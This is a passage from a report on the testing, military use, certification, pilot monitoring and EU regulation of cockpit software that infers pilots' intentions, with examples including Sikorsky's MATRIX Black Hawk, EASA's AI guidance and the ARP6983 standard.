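The result also affects how to test these systems, because software can predict a pilot's next action perfectly and still be wrong about what he wants. Bruni and colleagues got a higher correlation for actions than for priorities, as one would expect, although the two tests used different people and measures. To check an inferred goal, someone has to ask the pilot, tell him beforehand what to aim for, or rely on a judge who shares the software's assumptions about pilots.

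### How many tests a threshold needs

Most of the people in these tests were students, and most of the flying took place on a screen. The A-PiMod recordings used professional pilots, but only six crews. *A meta-model for comprehensive pilot modeling* (2024), a study of how pilots' goals shape their behaviour, tested two. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025), which chooses between a driver's plan and a self-driving car's, was evaluated partly on 40 scenarios with a simulated driver programmed to make mistakes. Such tests can't establish whether software is reliable enough to act, though small tests are a sensible way to start and a simulator is the only safe place to study gear failures.

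The rule for acting works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that the software is right about 90 per cent of the time when it reports 0.90. Correlations and overall error rates don't measure this. If the software were right every time it reported at least 0.90, engineers would need 29 such cases to be 95 per cent confident that its true accuracy was above 90 per cent. For a threshold of 0.99, they would need about 300, and a single error would mean collecting more. The cases also have to be independent, so 300 moments from the same approach would not count as 300 cases. Before an authority could certify a learned component to move a control, engineers would need data from about that many separate cases of pilots dealing with landing gear trouble.

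*Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes a platform that collects more data by recording what operators do in simulated search-and-rescue missions and the situations they face. The platform's designers are still working on the Bayesian inference that will use the recordings.

Even a large collection of simulator flights would give the wrong priors. Experimenters want to see pilots deal with trouble, so they might make the landing gear fail on every second approach, whereas an airline pilot may never see it fail. Software that learned its priors in the simulator would expect a retry far too often in service. The likelihoods might carry over, because a pilot who goes around pushes the throttle forward in both the simulator and the aircraft. The priors would have to come from records of ordinary flights.

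## Explicit tasking, pilot monitoring and certification, 2018 to 2026

DARPA's Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System, or ALIAS, began more than ten years ago as an attempt to build a removable kit that would automate much of the flying in existing aircraft. The helicopter maker Sikorsky developed its MATRIX software through the programme. An operator can use a tablet to tell MATRIX where to go, so the software doesn't have to infer that goal from the pilot's actions, as the Pilot's Associate did when a pilot wanted to land.

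### Flying a Black Hawk from a tablet

If a soldier wants a helicopter to collect a casualty from a forest clearing, then in outline he selects the clearing, the software plans a route, and the helicopter takes off, flies there and lands. This is a simple form of the delegation that Miller and Parasuraman proposed in 2007. The software still has to solve hard problems, such as avoiding wires and finding level ground, but sensors can help with these because solving them doesn't require inferring the soldier's intent.

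Army pilots tried this kind of control in October 2018 in a modified Sikorsky S-76. In February 2022, DARPA and Sikorsky flew a Black Hawk with nobody on board for the first time, according to Defense Daily's *Army's Work With H-60Mx Black Hawk To Inform Bringing Autonomy To MV-75*. AVweb's *Army Receives First Optionally Piloted Black Hawk* describes a later exercise, Northern Strike 25-2, in which a soldier who was not a pilot used a tablet to direct a Black Hawk. The helicopter carried cargo and flew simulated medical evacuations.

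In March 2026 the U.S. Army announced that it had received the H-60Mx, a Black Hawk that can fly with or without a pilot at the controls (U.S. Army, 2026). Sikorsky said the older Black Hawk that the H-60Mx is based on had flown hundreds of test hours (Taylor, 2026). The Army planned months of its own tests, including tests of how well people could control the helicopter from the ground and how it performed by itself in realistic missions.

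Wider use is still at the planning stage. The Army wants a kit that would fit hundreds of Black Hawks. It is also using the H-60Mx to prepare for autonomy in the MV-75, a tiltrotor that should reach its first unit in fiscal year 2030. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *Sikorsky Outlines New Black Hawk Upgrade Plans* listed autonomy software among upgrades meant to keep the Black Hawk in service past 2050.

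### What stating the goal costs

Once the soldier has selected the clearing, the software doesn't have to infer his destination, so it can't infer the wrong one as an associate could. If the aircraft flies somewhere else, an investigator can compare his entry with the flight path to see whether he or the software was at fault.

Explicit tasking takes the operator's time and attention. If, for example, entering a new goal takes 10 seconds, while noticing and undoing a wrong inference takes 25, inference saves time as long as it is wrong in fewer than 40 per cent of cases. That standard is easy to meet, which may help explain why the crews who tested the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate put up with imperfect display changes. But the calculation counts only time, so it suits errors like an unwanted map, which delays the crew by a few seconds, and not a landing in the wrong clearing, which could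 kill them.

A pilot's attention matters more near the ground. A helicopter flying at 120 knots covers half a nautical mile in 15 seconds, and a pilot flying low by hand can't safely look down at a tablet for that long. MATRIX removes this danger by flying the helicopter while he makes the entry. But unless he first tells it to stop, the helicopter will be half a nautical mile closer to a place he no longer wants to go by the time he finishes.

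An entered goal can also go out of date. If the soldiers on the ground move the casualty to another clearing and the operator is busy on the radio, the helicopter will continue to the first one. An associate might have noticed a crew searching the map for another landing site. An empty cockpit has no crew to observe, although software could in principle monitor the operator's use of the tablet.

Explicit tasking removes the need to guess where the operator wants to go, but he may also have a preference between arriving quickly and staying out of sight. If he doesn't enter that preference, the system uses a default chosen by its designers, which is still an assumption about what he wants.

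### Which military assistants infer intent

The Apache's decision aid is in service, but the Army did not ask for it to infer intent. VIPR, the Johns Hopkins prototype that models a fighter pilot's beliefs, was still awaiting a formal evaluation in 2024. In 2022 Northrop Grumman announced that it would build a prototype assistant for DARPA that uses an augmented-reality headset to guide Black Hawk pilots through expected and unexpected tasks. The announcement contained no test results.

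Descriptions of "AI copilots" can obscure the difference between these projects. MATRIX has flown real helicopters, but people supply its goal. VIPR is closer to the original idea of an associate, but its published evidence comes from a simulator. MATRIX's success in carrying out a pilot's plan is not evidence that VIPR can infer one.

Some civil developers also avoid inferring the pilot's goal. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes FOR-DEC AI, which Kairós Aeroespacial designed to help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says the pilot still makes the decisions. The system was one of ten finalists, from 50 entries, in a competition that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) held in September 2026, but reaching the final does not mean it is approved for flight.

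### What the existing rules require

Armed forces approve their own aircraft, but airliners need approval from a civil authority such as EASA or the FAA. Two of these authorities' existing rules for large aeroplanes would apply to a pilot's associate even if it contained no machine learning.

The first, numbered 25.1309 in both Europe and the United States, concerns system safety. Engineers list the ways a function could fail and grade each effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. Under the usual guidance, a major failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in ten million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion.

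Suppose an associate changes the screens when it infers a go-around, and engineers class a harmful wrong change as a major failure, allowed at most once in 100,000 flight hours. If the associate makes one such inference in every two-hour flight, it will make 50,000 in that time. If pilots catch and correct 99 of every 100 wrong changes, the software can be wrong 100 times in those 50,000 inferences, or once in 500. The A-PiMod model of airline pilots was wrong at about one point in 145, although it only had to recognise steps such as setting the flaps.

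This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that pilots will catch 99 errors out of 100, which is itself a pilot model. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS also relied on pilots to correct the software, so regulators would have good reason to ask how an associate's designers arrived at their figure.

The other rule, 25.1302, deals with crew error. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, allow the crew to intervene, and help them manage the mistakes they can reasonably be expected to make. An associate might show different pages after the same switch press because it has inferred different goals, and its designers would have to show that pilots could still predict the result. The eight pilots who flew the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate judged its behaviour almost always predictable, which is promising but far short of what an airliner would need.

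Authorities require more rigorous development of ordinary aviation software when a fault could have worse effects, but they don't assign the software its own failure probability. The levels run from E, where a fault would not affect safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic. Level C generally corresponds to a major failure. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that the central requirement is for developers to connect the software's behaviour to written requirements and test each of them.

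Machine learning breaks the connection between a written requirement and the part of the software that implements it. An engineer can write "infer a go-around when the pilot abandons the landing", but nobody can identify which of the trained model's parameters implement that requirement. The model will also make some errors even when it works as intended, so a certification authority would have to judge the rate of wrong inferences as part of the associate's normal performance.

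### New rules for learned software

EASA classifies aviation AI by how much a person is involved. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 systems as helping a person find information, analyze it or make decisions. Level 2 systems make decisions or take actions automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. An associate that suggests a route would fit Level 1, and one that loads the route itself would fit Level 2. One that rearranges the screens without asking is harder to place, because it helps the pilot find information but also takes an action.

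The engineering bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for developing aircraft systems with machine learning. They described the draft to the FAA in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The FAA published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | Published in March 2024 |
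| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Comments due by 12 August 2026 |
| EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for AI that assists people or works with them | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's replies pending in September |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Development of systems with supervised machine learning, up to level C | Draft |
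| FAA roadmap | Principles and planned work | First version published in 2024; not a set of certification rules |

EASA's proposal is the closest of these to binding requirements. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it is the first of two stages. The second will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation, so cockpit developers don't yet have final rules for their products. EASA can still consider a product in the meantime, because it already applies its guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements for novel features that existing rules don't adequately cover.

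The joint standard is late. In August 2025 its drafters were working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists a target of 31 December 2026.

The standard's first issue would exclude several methods that researchers have tried. It covers only supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on examples with known answers, and the model can't keep learning in service. That leaves out the copilot of Reddy and colleagues, which learned by reinforcement, and any assistant that keeps adjusting to a pilot's habits, as CAMA was designed to do. The standard also wouldn't apply to a hand-written plan-goal graph, which contains no machine learning. EASA's newest guidance (EASA, 2026) is broader because it adds symbolic AI, which includes such graphs.

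Under the draft, engineers still have to start with a hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if it calls for anything stricter than level C. This limit is sensible, but it works only if the assessment is right. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which usually leads to level C. If MCAS had been a learned function with the same classification, the limit might not have excluded it.

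The first issue also leaves out human factors, which EUROCAE plans to address in a separate report, still in draft. This is a large omission for an associate, because most of its risk comes from how pilots respond to it. EASA's framework does cover human factors. It says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the role expected of the human is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

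EASA's slide set *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence* includes an objective that a Level 2 system should carry no risk of "manipulating the end user's behaviour". Any useful advice influences behaviour. In the flight-planning experiments, for example, pilots chose different routes with different tools. EASA presumably means something worse than influence, but a designer would need to know when influence becomes manipulation. If an associate hides the fuel page because it has wrongly inferred that the pilot wants speed, it may steer him towards a fast route even though nobody intended to manipulate him.

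One principle in the FAA's roadmap is to avoid personifying AI and to treat it as a tool for which people are responsible. The terms "associate" and "virtual crew member" fit poorly with that principle. They don't prevent approval, but an applicant would have to state what the software does and which person is responsible for its errors. Another principle distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in use, as the joint standard also does.

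### Checking an inference against a mental state

Engineers can test a program that finds runways in camera images by comparing its output with the runway's surveyed position. They have no equivalent measurement for a program that infers a pilot's goals, because they can only infer those goals themselves from what the pilot says or does.

Operators in the OPAL test had to stop to answer questions about their goals. Engineers could ask after the flight instead, but by then the pilot knows how it ended, which may change what he remembers.

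Labelling a pilot's intent from his later behaviour can give the wrong answer, although it looks more objective. Suppose a pilot intends to land, but two minutes later a vehicle drives onto the runway and he goes around. If engineers label the earlier moment from what he eventually did, they will record that he intended a go-around, and software that correctly inferred the landing will be marked wrong. Software trained on many such labels will learn to predict what pilots eventually do instead of what they intend at the time. The labels are even less reliable when the associate's own advice has influenced what the pilot did.

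Errors in the labels limit what any test can show. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, a perfect program will appear to be wrong 5 per cent of the time, so engineers can't use the raw score to show that the error rate is below one in 500. They could question pilots more carefully. They could also keep only the cases in which several kinds of evidence agree, but these would tend to be the clear cases, and the software is most likely to fail on the unclear ones.

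For a display, engineers can avoid some of this by testing whether the help is useful instead of whether the inference is correct. They could show one group of pilots the landing-gear page automatically, let another group find it themselves, and compare how quickly and safely each group deals with the fault. They would also have to show some pilots the wrong page and measure the harm. Such a trial doesn't require establishing exactly what each pilot intended. It would be much less reassuring for software that moves the gear lever, because a single wrong inference could do harm before the pilot could correct it.

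The questions EASA suggests asking developers include what a system's operating limits are and what people should not use it for. For an associate, those limits have to include which goals it can represent, as well as the usual limits on weather or altitude. Engineers would also have to test whether the associate can detect that a crew has a goal it can't represent, such as diverting because of smoke.

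### Monitoring a pilot who has no colleague

Proposals to fly with fewer pilots give airlines and manufacturers another reason to measure the pilot's state. In extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

Research for EASA, completed in 2025, concluded that with existing cockpits, such flights could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as today's two-pilot operations. The problems included pilots falling asleep or becoming incapacitated, the lack of a second pilot to catch errors, grogginess after waking, and toilet breaks.

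A monitor could help with the first of these by tracking the pilot's eyes, posture or heartbeat. But serious incapacitation is rare, which makes false alarms a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that it happens once in 100,000 hours of flying alone, and that a monitor always detects it but also raises a false alarm every 1,000 hours. In 100,000 hours, the monitor will raise one real alarm and 100 false ones. If each alarm wakes the resting pilot, he will nearly always find his colleague awake and well.

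The monitor could first prompt the pilot to press a button. If healthy pilots responded to 99 of the 100 false alarms, only one false alarm would remain for each real emergency. The prompt would interrupt the pilot every thousand hours and add a few seconds' delay when the pilot really is unconscious.

Even a perfect monitor of this kind would replace only part of what a colleague does. It would detect whether a pilot is awake, which is much easier than inferring what he intends. An alert pilot can set the wrong altitude while his eyes and heartbeat look normal. Catching that error requires a system like GT-CATS, which compared actions with clearances, or a second person who can ask what he is doing.

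### Who may use the recordings

Developers need recordings of ordinary flights to estimate how often pilots have each goal. An employer could also use these recordings to identify which pilots get drowsy. EASA includes the use of sensitive personal data among its ethical concerns.

European airlines already analyse flight data from their larger aeroplanes to find unsafe trends. EU rules require these programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the people who supplied the data. Records of a pilot's eye movements and heartbeats are more personal than flight data, and European data-protection law gives health data extra protection. An airline can't simply rely on pilots' consent, because they may not feel free to refuse their employer.

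The aircraft could analyse the measurements on board and delete them at once. This would protect the pilot, but accident investigators could not check why the software classified him as asleep, and developers could not use the case to improve the software. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the data for a short time and give access only to safety staff outside the pilot's management. Pilots would have to trust that arrangement, because a pilot who thinks his manager is watching may behave differently and make the recordings less useful.

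### How the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to aviation mostly through aviation's own rules. Its Article 108 amended the EU's basic aviation law so that later rules for AI safety components must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as good data, human oversight and accuracy. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to those requirements. After politicians agreed on amendments, ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* reported that the Act's timetable had moved to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, including biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

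The Act prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Its introductory text says that emotions do not include physical states such as fatigue, and gives systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots as an example. The ban would therefore apply to a system that rated a pilot's cheerfulness for his employer, but not to a fatigue monitor used to prevent accidents.

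The law's treatment of intent inference is less obvious. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which can include physical and behavioural characteristics. The workplace ban mentions only emotions, but emotion recognition is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An associate that inferred a pilot's goal from his gaze might therefore face obligations that one using only switches and throttles would avoid. It isn't clear exactly which cockpit measurements count as biometric data, so lawyers would have to decide.

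The Act does not cover AI that is exclusively for military use. An associate in a fighter could therefore infer the pilot's intentions from his eyes without meeting these obligations, but a company selling the same software for airliners would have to work out which ones applied.
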